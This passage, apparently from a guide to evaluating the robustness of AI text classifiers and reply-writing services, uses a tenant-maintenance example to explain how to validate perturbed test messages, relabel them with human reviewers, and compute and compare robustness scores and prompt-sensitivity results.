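Validity checks can also change which service looks best. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models that return a choice, a yes-or-no verdict or a score, much as the maintenance service does. They searched for altered texts that caused errors in a model called Jev, then tried those texts on five other models. An error counted as confirmed only if two language models, working separately and without seeing the original label, both gave that label to the altered text. Counting only confirmed errors lowered the attack success rate on Jev from 69.7% to 36.6%. A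 model called Bosun looked the most robust of the six before the check, with the lowest rate (38.9%), but had the second-highest rate after it (22.5%).

How much the check lowers the success rate also depends on the task. For Jev, the rate fell from 98.0% to 20.4% when the task was to pick a relevant passage, but didn't change when the task was to pick a software function. The flat-letting company therefore can't assume that the rejection rate from someone else's test applies to its own service.

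### What automatic filters miss

Software can sort thousands of altered messages before anyone reads them. Gui and colleagues built several automatic checks into TextFlint, including the share of words replaced, the number of characters edited, and how predictable the text is to a small language model. These checks find texts that have changed a lot or read badly, but they don't test whether the correct answer has changed. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, the number of altered words had no measurable effect on whether people kept the original label. Grammar checkers are also a poor substitute for readers. One found errors in only 17.7% of the altered texts, while people said the attack had introduced errors in 40.6%.

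Embedding similarity, which many attacks use to check meaning, is particularly bad at spotting negation. A rough model shows why. Represent each word by an arrow of length 1, at right angles to the arrows for all other words, and represent a sentence by the sum of its arrows. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when two sentences point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If two sentences of $n$ different words have all but one word in common, their similarity is

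$$\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For "The smoke alarm is now working" and "The smoke alarm is not working", this gives 5/6, or 0.83. For a 50-word message with one word replaced, it gives 0.98, the threshold that Morris and colleagues chose for their stricter checks. The score does not depend on what the replaced word means. Real sentence embeddings are more sophisticated than a sum of words, but a sentence and its negation still tend to be close together because they share a topic and nearly all their words. The valid rewording about a flood pouring onto the cooker shares almost no words with the original and may score lower. If it does, no threshold would keep the rewording and reject the negation.

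TextFooler made this kind of mistake when it changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable" in one of the movie reviews. The new text passed its similarity checks, and BERT's answer went from "negative" with 84% confidence to "positive" with almost 100%. TextFooler had chosen the replacement word using a type of word embedding designed to keep opposites apart.

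The tester can do better here with a simple rule that flags every message in which the change added, removed or altered a negative word ("not", "never", "hardly"), a number, or a word for a hazard, and have a person read the flagged messages. For one attack, Wang and colleagues also used synonym dictionaries to filter out antonyms, because the language model that suggested the replacements didn't distinguish them from synonyms.

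Language models can also do some of the reading, but they may share the service's weaknesses. If both the model and the service misread a misspelled message that any tenant could understand, the model will reject the message and the service will look better than it is. People should therefore read at least a sample of the messages the model rejects.

### Relabelling by people

Reviewers should label the altered messages as if they were ordinary ones, without seeing the original message, the expected label or the service's answer. A reviewer who knows that a message is supposed to be urgent will more easily read it as urgent. If reviewers must also judge whether the meaning has changed, they have to see the two versions side by side, and the wording of the question matters. Morris and colleagues warn that people asked how "similar" two texts are tend to give high ratings to texts that share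 most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

Mixing in some unaltered messages, as Dyrmishi and colleagues did, helps show how often reviewers disagree with the original label. No reviewer should see both versions of the same message. Reviewers also need to understand the task. Wang and colleagues gave each candidate 20 practice texts and accepted only candidates who labelled at least 85% of them correctly. For one task, 33 of the 100 candidates qualified.

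The tester then measures how well the reviewers agree. Raw agreement is misleading when one label is rare. If 5% of messages are urgent, two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 90.5% of the time. Fleiss's kappa, the measure in AdvGLUE, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P$ is the share of pairs of reviewers who agree and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose 20% of labels are "urgent" and pairs of reviewers agree 90% of the time. Chance agreement is $0.2^2 + 0.8^2 = 0.68$, so kappa is $0.22/0.32$, or about 0.69. Wang and colleagues describe values from 0.4 to 0.6 as moderate agreement and from 0.6 to 0.8 as substantial.

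On their sentiment task, kappa averaged 0.26 before they removed disputed texts and 0.52 afterwards. Some of that rise was inevitable because they had removed the texts people disagreed about, so the first figure is the better guide to how ambiguous the altered messages were.

There also has to be a rule for disputes, fixed before the reviewing starts. In AdvGLUE, five people labelled each text. It stayed in the test only if at least four chose the same label and that label matched the original. A rule this strict removes some good messages. Suppose each reviewer labels a clear message correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least four of the five are right is

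$$0.9^5 + 5 \times 0.9^4 \times 0.1 \approx 0.92,$$

so the rule would reject 8% of perfectly clear messages. A simple majority would reject under 1% of them, but it would also let through more of the ambiguous ones. The unaltered messages in the mix show how large this loss really is.

If nearly all the reviewers agree on a new label, the tester can still use the message. The dripping tap message is a good test case with the known answer "not urgent", as long as the tester reports its result separately from the invariance test.

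Finally, the tester should publish the rejection rate for each kind of change, with separate figures for rejections by software and by people. AdvGLUE's abstract did not separate the two, which led readers to think that 90% of altered texts were invalid. Human review is affordable for short messages. Morris and colleagues paid $0.06 per judgement in 2020, and at that price five labels for each of 1,000 messages would cost $300.

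### Correcting the failure rate

Suppose the company tests 1,000 changed messages and marks 300 as failures, a rate of 30%. Reviewers then reject 200 of the 1,000 as invalid, including 150 of the failures. This leaves 150 failures among 800 valid messages:

$$\frac{300 - 150}{1000 - 200} = \frac{150}{800} = 18.75\%.$$

The rate falls because reviewers rejected half of the failures as invalid but only 50 of the 700 passes, or 7%. This pattern is natural for a service that classifies messages accurately, since a change in meaning can change the correct label.

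The correction can also raise the failure rate. If only 20 of the 200 invalid messages had been among the failures, the corrected rate would be 280 in 800, or 35%. The service would have kept its old label for the other 180 invalid messages, even though that label was no longer clearly correct. Some of those passes would be real errors, which the tester can find by checking where the reviewers agreed on a new label.

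The reviewers therefore have to read the passes as well as the failures. If they had read only the 300 failures, they would have removed 150 messages and reported 150 failures in 850, or 17.6%. The difference is small here, but it grows with the number of invalid passes. If there are too many passes to read, they can estimate how many are invalid from a random sample.

An attack success rate needs a different correction, because its denominator counts source inputs. Suppose a search finds one wrongly answered version for each of 300 source messages, out of 1,000 that the service had labelled correctly, and reviewers reject 150 of those versions. The source messages are still valid, so the denominator stays at 1,000 and the rate falls from 30% to 15%. Lan and colleagues also left the denominator unchanged when they removed invalid texts. However, 15% may be too low if the search stopped at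 the first wrong label, because a longer search might have found valid versions to replace the rejected ones. The tester should resume those 150 searches before reporting the rate.

### Hard messages and unreadable ones

One objection is that real tenants do send garbled and ambiguous messages. If the tester removes every message that reviewers find difficult, the service may pass the test and then fail when a tenant types in a panic.

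The objection applies to filters that reject messages for being odd, misspelled or ungrammatical. AdvGLUE's rule avoids this problem because it depends only on whether people agree on the label. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept texts with typos and broken grammar if the annotators still agreed. "Watet coming thru celing!!" would stay in the test because every reviewer would call it urgent.

The choice of reviewers matters for the same reason. People who don't know the word "bairn" might reject a message that the company's staff understand. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers' proficiency in English made no difference to how they labelled the reviews, but sentiment in a short review may be easier to judge than danger in a message full of local words. It is safer to choose reviewers who know how the company's customers write.

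Messages that even suitable reviewers can't read or agree on belong in a separate test, where the expected behaviour is a referral to staff or a question to the tenant. For example, the service should ask what "Sarks on the hob" means, since a wrong guess could leave a tenant with a sparking cooker overnight. If the service can only answer "urgent" or "not urgent", the company might decide in advance that "urgent" is the right answer whenever a message could describe a danger.

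Suppose 90 of the 200 rejected messages were unreadable or disputed, and the service referred 60 of those 90 to staff. It handled two thirds of them correctly. The tester also has to count how many clear messages the service refers, because a service that referred every message would get a perfect score on the 90.

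## Calculating robustness scores

After the review, the tester knows whether the service labelled the source version of each remaining message correctly, and whether it labelled the changed version correctly. Most robustness scores for a single kind of change come from counting the messages with each of the four possible combinations of these results.

Suppose two services each label 900 of 1,000 source messages correctly, and 850 after the tester adds a typo to every message.

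| Source version | Changed version | Count | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | $a$ | 850 | 770 |
| Right | Wrong | $b$ | 50 | 130 |
| Wrong | Right | $c$ | 0 | 80 |
| Wrong | Wrong | $d$ | 100 | 20 |

### Scores from the four counts

With $n$ for the total number of messages, the scores are:

| Score | Formula | Question it answers | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
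| Source accuracy | $(a+b)/n$ | How often is the service right before the change? | 90% | 90% |
| Perturbed accuracy | $(a+c)/n$ | How often is it right after the change? | 85% | 85% |
| Absolute performance drop | $(b-c)/n$ | How many points of accuracy does the change cost? | 5 points | 5 points |
| Relative performance drop | $(b-c)/(a+b)$ | How large is that cost compared with the source accuracy? | 5.6% | 5.6% |
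| Change rate | $(b+c)/n$ | How often does the label change? | 5% | 21% |
| Share of right answers lost | $b/(a+b)$ | How often does the change spoil a right answer? | 5.6% | 14.4% |
| Worst-case accuracy | $a/n$ | How often is the service right on both versions? | 85% | 77% |

(The formula for the change rate assumes two labels. With three or more, a wrong label can also change to a different wrong label, and the tester has to count those cases too.)

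If every tenant made a typo like these, both services would make 150 mistakes per 1,000 messages, so the performance drop is the right score for estimating the total number of errors. But Service 2's labels depend much more on small differences in spelling. Its 80 corrections offer little reassurance, because a typo doesn't make a message easier to understand. Those messages were probably borderline cases, and a different typo could make their labels wrong again.

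A customer can't work out the change rate from a supplier's accuracy figures alone. If the accuracies are 90% and 85%, the change rate could be anywhere from 5% to 25%, so the customer needs either the four counts or the results for each message.

When the changed versions come from an adversarial search, the share of right answers lost is called the attack success rate. It is easy to confuse with the ISO/IEC draft's measure, the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum change. Suppose a service labels 900 of 1,000 messages correctly, and a search finds a wrongly labelled version for 300 of those 900. The attack success rate is 300/900, or 33%. The misclassification rate, read literally, also includes the 100 messages that were wrong from the start, so it is 400/1,000, or 40%.

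### Two ways to calculate a relative drop

The relative drop in the table comes from the totals. A tester can also calculate a relative drop for each message and then take the average, which gives a different answer. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, examine this version, called the performance drop rate. If $s_i$ is the score on source message $i$ and $p_i$ is the average score on its changed versions, the rate for that message is

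$$1 - \frac{p_i}{s_i}.$$

If both scores are zero, the rate counts as zero. If the service got the source message wrong but a changed version right, the formula divides by zero, so testers leave the message out of the average. For Service 1, the average is 50/1,000, or 5.0%. For Service 2, the average excludes the 80 corrections and is 130/920, or 14.1%. Two testers could therefore use the same labels and disagree about whether the services have the same relative drop.

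The performance drop rate also treats gains and losses unequally. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 is a drop of 87.5%, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 is a gain of 700%, so one such gain cancels out eight such losses. Ackerman and colleagues propose Cohen's $h$ instead, a standard statistical measure of the difference between two proportions:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_i} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{s_i}.$$

Dividing by $\pi$ gives a scale from −1 to 1. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 then scores −0.5, and the reverse scores +0.5. The formula works even if the source score is zero.

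They used this measure to test seven open models, all now old, with typos, changes of capitalisation, paraphrases and irrelevant passages. Answers often changed in both directions. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Chat at recognising abusive statements fell from 71% to 67%, and the model's average score on the −1 to 1 scale was only −0.04. When the researchers ignored the direction of each change, the average was 0.18, so much of the change had cancelled out in the first average, as it does for Service 2. To measure how much answers change, a tester has to remove the minus signs from the messages' scores before averaging them.

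### Weak services and constant ones

A performance drop is hard to interpret without the original accuracy, because a service that is usually wrong has little accuracy to lose. In the same experiment, Google's Flan-T5-XXL answered 13% of a set of factual questions correctly both before and after the changes, while Mixtral-Instruct fell from 39% to 36%. Flan-T5-XXL was more robust as measured by performance drop, but Mixtral-Instruct still answered almost three times as many of the changed questions correctly.

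A service that gives every message the same label is an even more extreme case. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 messages are urgent and a broken service labels every message "not urgent". It misses all 50 urgent messages, but its accuracy is 95% before and after any change. Its performance drop, change rate and attack success rate are all zero, and its worst-case accuracy is 95%. It scores better than both Service 1 and Service 2 on every measure in the table.

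The remedy is to calculate every score separately for urgent messages and for the rest. On urgent messages, the broken service has a source accuracy of 0%, which makes the fault obvious. Its attack success rate on them can't be calculated, because it gave no correct answers to attack.

### Why worst-case accuracy needs a fixed number of versions

When each source message has several changed versions, worst-case accuracy is the share of source messages for which the service labels the original and every changed version correctly. Adding versions can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, because each one is another chance for the service to make an error.

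Suppose a message that the service first labels correctly survives each change with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that it survives five changes is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77.$$

For a service with a source accuracy of 90%, the figures are:

| Changed versions per message | Right answers that survive every version | Worst-case accuracy | Average accuracy on changed versions, wrong answers staying wrong |
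|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 77% | 70% | 86% |
| 10 | 60% | 54% | 86% |
| 20 | 36% | 32% | 86% |

The service is the same in every row, but a supplier that tested one version and reported 86% would look far better than one that tested 20 and reported 32%. The tester therefore has to fix the number of versions in advance and report it with the score.

In practice, failures under different changes aren't independent, because a message that the service only just labels correctly is likely to fail under several of them. If each of five changes makes the service mislabel 5% of the messages it originally labelled correctly, 95% stay correct under all five when the same messages fail each time, but only 75% do when different messages fail each time. The tester therefore can't work out this percentage from the average drop in accuracy and has to count the messages that stay correct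 under every change.

The versions must also be the same kind of edit, since five swapped letters and five missing words would both count as five versions. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service with a catalogue of 68 named changes, points out that "typos" may mean different things in different studies.

Invalid versions distort this score more than they would an average. If each source message has five changed versions and 2% of versions are invalid, about 10% of messages will have at least one invalid version, and one apparent failure is enough to count the whole message as wrong. Removing invalid versions creates a smaller problem, because a service can more easily get every version right when a message has two left instead of five. The tester should therefore replace rejected versions where possible.

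### Scores for severity and for searches

Accuracy by severity answers a different question, namely how much of a change the service can take. The tester measures accuracy separately at each dose:

$$A(s) = \frac{\text{messages labelled correctly at dose } s}{\text{all messages tested at dose } s}.$$

Suppose one service scores 88%, 80% and 60% with one, three and five typos per message, and a second scores 84%, 79% and 76%. The second has the higher average, 79.7% against 76%, but the first is the better choice if tenants rarely make more than three typos. It's best to use the same messages at every typo level and to keep the earlier typos when adding more. Otherwise, a lower score may only mean that one batch of messages was harder.

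For an adversarial search, the mean number of queries to failure measures how much work it takes to find an error. This mean can be misleading if it leaves out searches that never succeed. Suppose each search starts from a correctly labelled message and is limited to 100 queries. On one service, 10 of 100 searches find an error, after 20 queries each. On another, 90 of 100 do, after 60 queries each. Averaging only the successful searches gives 20 and 60, so the first service looks three times easier to break, even though 90% of the searches on it found no error.

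Counting every unsuccessful search as 100 calls gives a more sensible result:

$$\frac{10 \times 20 + 90 \times 100}{100} = 92 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{90 \times 60 + 10 \times 100}{100} = 64.$$

Both figures are minimums, since nobody knows how many more calls the unsuccessful searches would have needed. The tester should report them with the budget and the attack success rate.

### How HELM measured robustness

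The best-known use of worst-case accuracy is HELM, a benchmark from Stanford that covered 30 language models. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) defines robustness as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_j \, m\big(f(T_j(x_i)),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is a source input, $y_i$ its correct answer, $T_j(x_i)$ one version of the input, $f$ the model, and $m$ the score for one answer. The formula takes each input's lowest score over all its versions and averages these minimums. HELM always included the unchanged input among the versions, so a model's robustness could never be higher than its accuracy.

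HELM tested mild, natural changes to the text, such as different capitalisation and common misspellings. It left out adversarial searches because they need too many queries. It also tested changes that should alter the answer, but only on the two datasets that already had suitable altered texts.

Some scores dropped sharply. On questions about stories, for example, the accuracy of TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, fell from 72.6%, the third-best, to 38.9%. The lower figure counts only the model's worst result across the versions of each question, so the average loss from any one change, such as an ordinary misspelling, may have been much smaller than 34 points.

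For a model that does no better than chance, worst-case accuracy mostly measures how often its guesses change between versions of an input. Meta's OPT was at chance level when it had to say whether comments mentioning Black people were toxic, and its accuracy fell from 51.3% to 8.8% in the worst case. A model that guesses afresh each time will get all four versions of a two-way question right only 6% of the time ($0.5^4$). A model that always answered "toxic" would have kept its original score.

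HELM found strong correlations between accuracy and robustness. Its successor, *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), dropped the robustness test because the scores, "at least the simple ones", followed accuracy so closely. But part of this correlation comes from the formula. For answers that are either right or wrong, worst-case accuracy is source accuracy multiplied by the share of right answers that stay right when the input is altered. If every model kept 80% of its right answers, robustness scores would correlate perfectly with accuracy, even though all the models were equally stable. The correlation is also little help to a company choosing between two similar services, because similar models can differ greatly in how much they lose to typos, as the two Qwen models did.

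The 2025 version of HELM, described in *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025), has five tests of ability and lists no robustness score. HELM has been in maintenance mode since 1 June 2026, according to the project's documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* (Stanford CRFM).

### What other evaluations report

No single measure has replaced HELM's. *Dynaboard* (2021), an earlier evaluation platform, reports the percentage of predictions that stay the same after typos and similar changes. This is 100% minus the change rate, so a model that always gives the same answer would score 100%.

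Evaluations from 2026 differ just as much:

- *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) reports the change in score with its sign, and also the average size of the change regardless of sign. The underlying score is the similarity between the model's solution and a reference solution, which brings in the problems of scoring generated text.
- *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tests a model that marks students' answers. It reports accuracy and two measures of agreement with the correct marks, separately for each kind of change. Paraphrases made almost no difference, typos and scanning errors lowered performance, and synonyms did the most harm. In some cases, though, the synonym had changed the meaning of the student's answer.
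- *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) averages accuracy on clean text and on five kinds of character-level change into one figure. Its new model scores 29.00%, against 28.87% and 27.73% for two others. The task is to choose one of four endings, so guessing would give about 25%, and the ranking says little about how robust a useful model would be.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes new metrics and rates them highly for sensitivity to changes that affect robustness. These ratings are qualitative judgements, so they don't settle which metric a tester should use.

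### One combined score

A company that has to buy one service will end up ranking the options, even if it doesn't calculate a ranking. A combined score makes the basis of that ranking explicit and is easy to track from year to year. It also stops a supplier from quoting only the best of a dozen separate scores. These are good reasons to use a combined score only if the company can defend the weights used to calculate it.

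Suppose supplier X's service scores 92% on messages with typos and 70% on messages with quoted email threads, while supplier Y's scores 84% and 82%. With equal weights, Y wins by 83% to 81%. If typos count for 80% of the score, X wins by 87.6% to 83.6%. The two tie when typos count for 60%, and X wins at any higher weight. The right weights depend on how common each problem is in real traffic and how much harm each error does, which the test results don't show.

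A plain average of robustness scores still weights each kind of text change, according to how many changes of that kind someone happened to program. Any change left out gets a weight of zero. In *NL-Augmenter* (2021), which tested models with a large collection of text changes, a version of RoBERTa lost over 31% of its performance to character-level changes but only 4.4% to vocabulary changes. At those rates, a plain average over ten character-level changes and two vocabulary changes would give a drop of about 27%, while two character-level changes and ten vocabulary changes would give about 9%. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) found a related problem in HELM, whose choice of test scenarios gave rankings with low reliability.

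The weakest-link method avoids weights by ranking each service on its lowest score. *Position* (2026) compares this method with the mean on HELM's published results, which cover different tasks instead of different perturbations. For 22 models on *HELM Capabilities*, the two rankings agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.87. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 5th by mean to 12th by lowest score because it scored 0.28 on a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems. For 54 models on *HELM Lite*, no model was in the top five of both rankings.

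Scoring by the weakest link would suit the maintenance service if a single serious weakness could put a tenant in danger. But if one test is much harder than the others, services are ranked on that test alone, and a service gets no credit for improving on the others.

A third method is the mean win rate, which is how often a model beats the other models, averaged over the tests. HELM used it at first because its tests had different scales. Xu, Mai and Liang switched to the mean score because a model's win rate depends on which other models are compared, and because tiny differences in score can reverse the order. But the mean score is easier to manipulate, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), because large gains on relatively few tasks can change the ranking, while raising a model's win rate takes improvement across many tasks. A supplier could therefore train heavily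 on typos and climb the company's ranking without handling quoted threads any better.

The company can still use a combined score to choose between suppliers if it sets the weights before seeing the results and publishes the weights with the separate scores. A reader with different priorities, such as a landlord whose tenants mostly forward old emails, can then recalculate the ranking. The company should also set a minimum score for each serious risk, such as missed gas leaks, much as the ISO/IEC draft requires one for each part of the domain.

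## Testing services that generate free text

A service that writes its own answers is harder to test than one that chooses a label. Suppose the flat-letting company's service also writes a reply to each tenant. If a tenant reports water coming through the kitchen ceiling, "Turn off the stopcock under the sink; an engineer will come tonight" is a good reply. So is "Someone is on the way. Please shut off your water meanwhile", though the two share few words. The service may also write a different reply each time it receives the same message. A tester who failed every change of wording would fail nearly every reply, so the tester has to compare the substance: whether an engineer is coming tonight, what the tenant should do until then, and whether any of the advice is dangerous.

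Replacing a free-text test with a multiple-choice one can give misleading results. In *EduArt* (2026), a set of art history questions for language models, models that scored above 94% on multiple-choice questions could fall below 25% when they had to complete a text in their own words.

### Why two replies differ

Three things can make one reply differ from another, and different people control them:

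| Source of variation | Who controls it | How to test it separately |
|---|---|---|
| The user's wording | The tenant | Change the message and keep everything else the same |
| The prompt and output format | The operator, meaning whoever writes the service's instructions | Reword or reformat the instructions and keep the messages the same |
| Random sampling | The supplier, and the operator if the API offers the setting | Send exactly the same request several times |

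A language model writes by sampling each word, or piece of a word, from a list of options with different probabilities, so the same input can produce different text. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely options. Setting it to zero removes most of this randomness, but not always all of it.

A full test covers every combination of the three sources of variation. With 200 messages in two versions, three prompts and five runs of each combination, the company needs 6,000 calls. If the supplier has fixed the prompt, 2,000 calls are enough.

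*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses a design that requires less computation. For each question, it measures sampling variation with 10 runs of one prompt, and sensitivity to the prompt with 30 wordings at temperature zero. If a model gives fewer than two valid answers in the 10 runs, the paper records its sampling variation as undefined instead of zero, because a model that refused to answer would otherwise look perfectly stable.

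According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaging over more messages, prompt wordings and runs reduces the uncertainty caused by variation between them, but not the uncertainty caused by choosing a particular model, temperature or scoring method. If the company might change one of those choices later, it should repeat the test with the alternatives and report each result.

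### Subtracting the differences between identical runs

Suppose the company sends the same 1,000 messages twice, and 6% of the replies differ in substance between the two runs. It then compares replies to the original messages with replies to misspelled versions, and 9% differ. Only the 3-point excess is evidence that the misspellings had an effect. A tester who skipped the repeat run would attribute the full 9% to the misspellings.

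The repeat run should include the misspelled messages too. To see why, suppose every reply either sends an engineer tonight or tells the tenant to wait. For one message, let $p$ be the probability that the service sends an engineer, and $q$ the same probability for the misspelled version. The chances that two replies disagree are:

- $2p(1-p)$ for two runs on the original
- $2q(1-q)$ for two runs on the misspelled version
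- $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$ for one run on each.

Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

$$(p-q)^2,$$

which is zero only if the misspelling made no difference to the probabilities. If the tester repeats only the original, this can go badly wrong. Take a message with $p = 0.5$ and $q = 1$. The misspelling has changed the service's behaviour a great deal, but two runs on the original disagree half the time, and so do one run on each version. The excess over the original's own variation is zero. With both repeat runs, the average is 25%, and the excess is 25 points.

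Because the change in probability is squared, a 3-point excess could come from 3% of messages whose reply always changes, or from 12% of messages where the probability moves by 50 points, since $0.12 \times 0.5^2 = 0.03$. The excess therefore doesn't measure the share of messages affected.

Run-to-run differences are often too large to ignore. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, ran each question five times with the same model and prompt, and 42.3% of these groups contained more than one answer. The size of the problem also depends on what the tester measures. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each answered 10 prompts 100 times. Repeated runs accounted for about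 11% of the variation in how original the ideas were, but 34% of the variation in how many ideas there were. The prompts accounted for 36% and 4%, respectively. (Some of the prompts did more than reword the request. One assigned the model a creative persona, for example, so 36% is too high for wording alone.)

### Prompt format and wording in older models

In an early study of prompts, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting, such as colons, spaces, capital letters and the numbering of options. They tried 10 random formats on each of 53 classification tasks and measured the spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. In one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised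 accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

The formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points with one format, the other model won by at least two points with a different format 14% of the time. GPT-3.5 was also sensitive to format, with a median spread of 6.4 points over 320 formats. Testing it needed only API access and cost less than $10 per task on average.

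In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested how rewording the instructions affects language models' performance. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with about 6.5 million test cases in all. Most tasks had about 175 to 240 checked paraphrases of the instructions. On one task, T0pp ranked first with one paraphrase and ninth with another. When asked which of two words was longer, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 4% of questions correctly, and 70% when the two words were in quotation marks.

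They proposed different scores for different users. A company that builds one application can choose its own prompt, so it should compare models by their best prompt, checked on new messages. A model developer can't know what prompts customers will write and should report the average. For products that need both, they combine the two:

$$\text{combined score} = \bigl(1 - (\text{best} - \text{average})\bigr) \times \text{best}.$$

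On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B tied for the best top score, 0.74, but its average was 0.17. Its combined score is therefore $0.43 \times 0.74$, or about 0.32.

The maintenance company's tenants never see its prompt, so one prompt that works well is enough until somebody edits it. Sensitivity to the prompt's wording matters more when the company compares suppliers, because a prompt written for the current supplier's model may put other suppliers' models at a disadvantage.

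A bad instruction can do more damage than a bad message because it affects every answer. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched for harmful changes to the instructions, using attacks designed for ordinary inputs, such as TextFooler. They made 4,788 altered prompts for 13 datasets. The most harmful attack, which replaced words, lowered performance by an average of 33%. Across all the attacks, performance fell by 21% when prompts included three worked examples, compared with about 33% when they had none.

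Averaged over the attacks, Vicuna-13B lost 69% of its performance, ChatGPT 18% and GPT-4 8%. A search on GPT-4 would have cost too much, so the researchers tested it with prompts that the search had found for ChatGPT. Prompts found for one model generally did little harm to others, so the 8% is probably too low.

### Whether newer models are still as sensitive

Some of the sensitivity in these experiments came from the scoring method. Sclar and colleagues had already seen a sign of this. When they checked whether the output began with the right answer, a single formatting change moved accuracy by at least five percentage points 24% of the time. The figure fell to 11% when they instead compared the probabilities of the possible answers.

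Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, went further and argued that most of the problem was in the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompts each. The usual method for scoring multiple-choice questions uses the probabilities a model assigns to the options, even if the model would have begun its answer with other words, such as "I have chosen option". Scored this way, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model instead wrote out its answer and another language model compared it with the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent, with the average rank correlation between prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

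Llama 2, an older model from 2023, showed the same pattern, so improvements in newer models don't explain it. Its standard deviation was 14 points with the old scoring and less than 2 with the new one. On mathematics problems, careful rules that recognised equivalent expressions worked about as well as the language-model judge.

However, a stable average can hide many changed answers, as in the example of the two services with the same performance drop. Human reviewers checked a sample of answers from the experiment. Only 73% of the questions were answered correctly with all 12 prompts or incorrectly with all 12. For a set of very hard science questions, the share was 52%. The models ran without random sampling, so the prompts probably caused most of these changes. "More robust than previously believed" is a fair reading of the results, but answers still changed between right and wrong for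 27% of the questions, which is a lot.

A scoring problem can also be a real fault in a service. Mehta tested four models with five output formats and counted any answer that software couldn't read as wrong. One format asked for JSON, a strict layout that programs can read, with no extra text. Microsoft's Phi-4 began 85.3% of these answers with a formatting mark that broke the layout, and its accuracy was 0.7%. Many of its answers may well have been right apart from the formatting. But if the maintenance service has to pass its answers to a booking system in JSON, an unreadable answer means that no engineer comes. The company should report the share of readable answers separately from the share of right ones. Many suppliers offer a setting that forces valid JSON, which may fix the formatting without correcting wrong answers.

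Mehta's results also show how much models can differ. Phi-4 had an average gap of 76 points between its best and worst format, while Qwen-2.5-72B had a gap of 2.4. All four models date from 2024 or earlier. The experiment also limited answers to 24 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is hardly enough for the one format that asked for reasoning before the answer, so some of the gaps may come from this limit.

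The accuracy gap between the best and worst formats is a poor measure when results are noisy, because it can't be negative. Suppose a service is right 80% of the time whatever the format, and a tester tries ten formats, each on a separate batch of 100 messages. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 12 percentage points. Using the same messages for every format removes much of this gap, and the tester can estimate how much is left from repeat runs.

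The best evidence on more recent models comes from Romanou and colleagues, who tested the 2025 models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on average under the most harmful change of each type.

| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
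| Stray characters around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

The two commercial models handled stray characters much better than the small open model, but GPT-5 lost as much performance as the small model when words were damaged. The extreme sensitivity to formatting in the 2023 results may therefore be fading, but sensitivity to typos is not. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Every figure is somewhat higher than a typical loss because it reflects the most harmful change. Each test ran only once, so the losses also include some run-to-run variation.

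Romanou and colleagues also report that changes to the input can account for up to half of the variance in a model's performance. An excellent service can have a share this high because it makes few other errors. Suppose a service gets 98% of messages right in every version and the other 2% right in half of their versions. Its accuracy is 99%, so the total variance is $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$. The 2% contribute $0.02 \times 0.25 = 0.005$, or about half of the total.

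Researchers still disagree about how serious prompt sensitivity is. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes it as well documented, but one of the paper's most striking examples is a 45-point gap for Llama 2, an older model. A company using a newer model can find out how sensitive its own service is by trying a few prompts, repeating the runs and using a scoring method that recognises correct answers in any wording.

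### Deciding whether two answers agree

The simplest method is to extract the part of the answer that matters and check for an exact match. The company could have the service put "engineer tonight: yes" or "no" in a separate field and compare only that field. This check is easy to run and anyone can repeat it, but it ignores the rest of the reply. Two replies may both have "yes" in the field even though one of them also tells the tenant to touch a wet fuse box.

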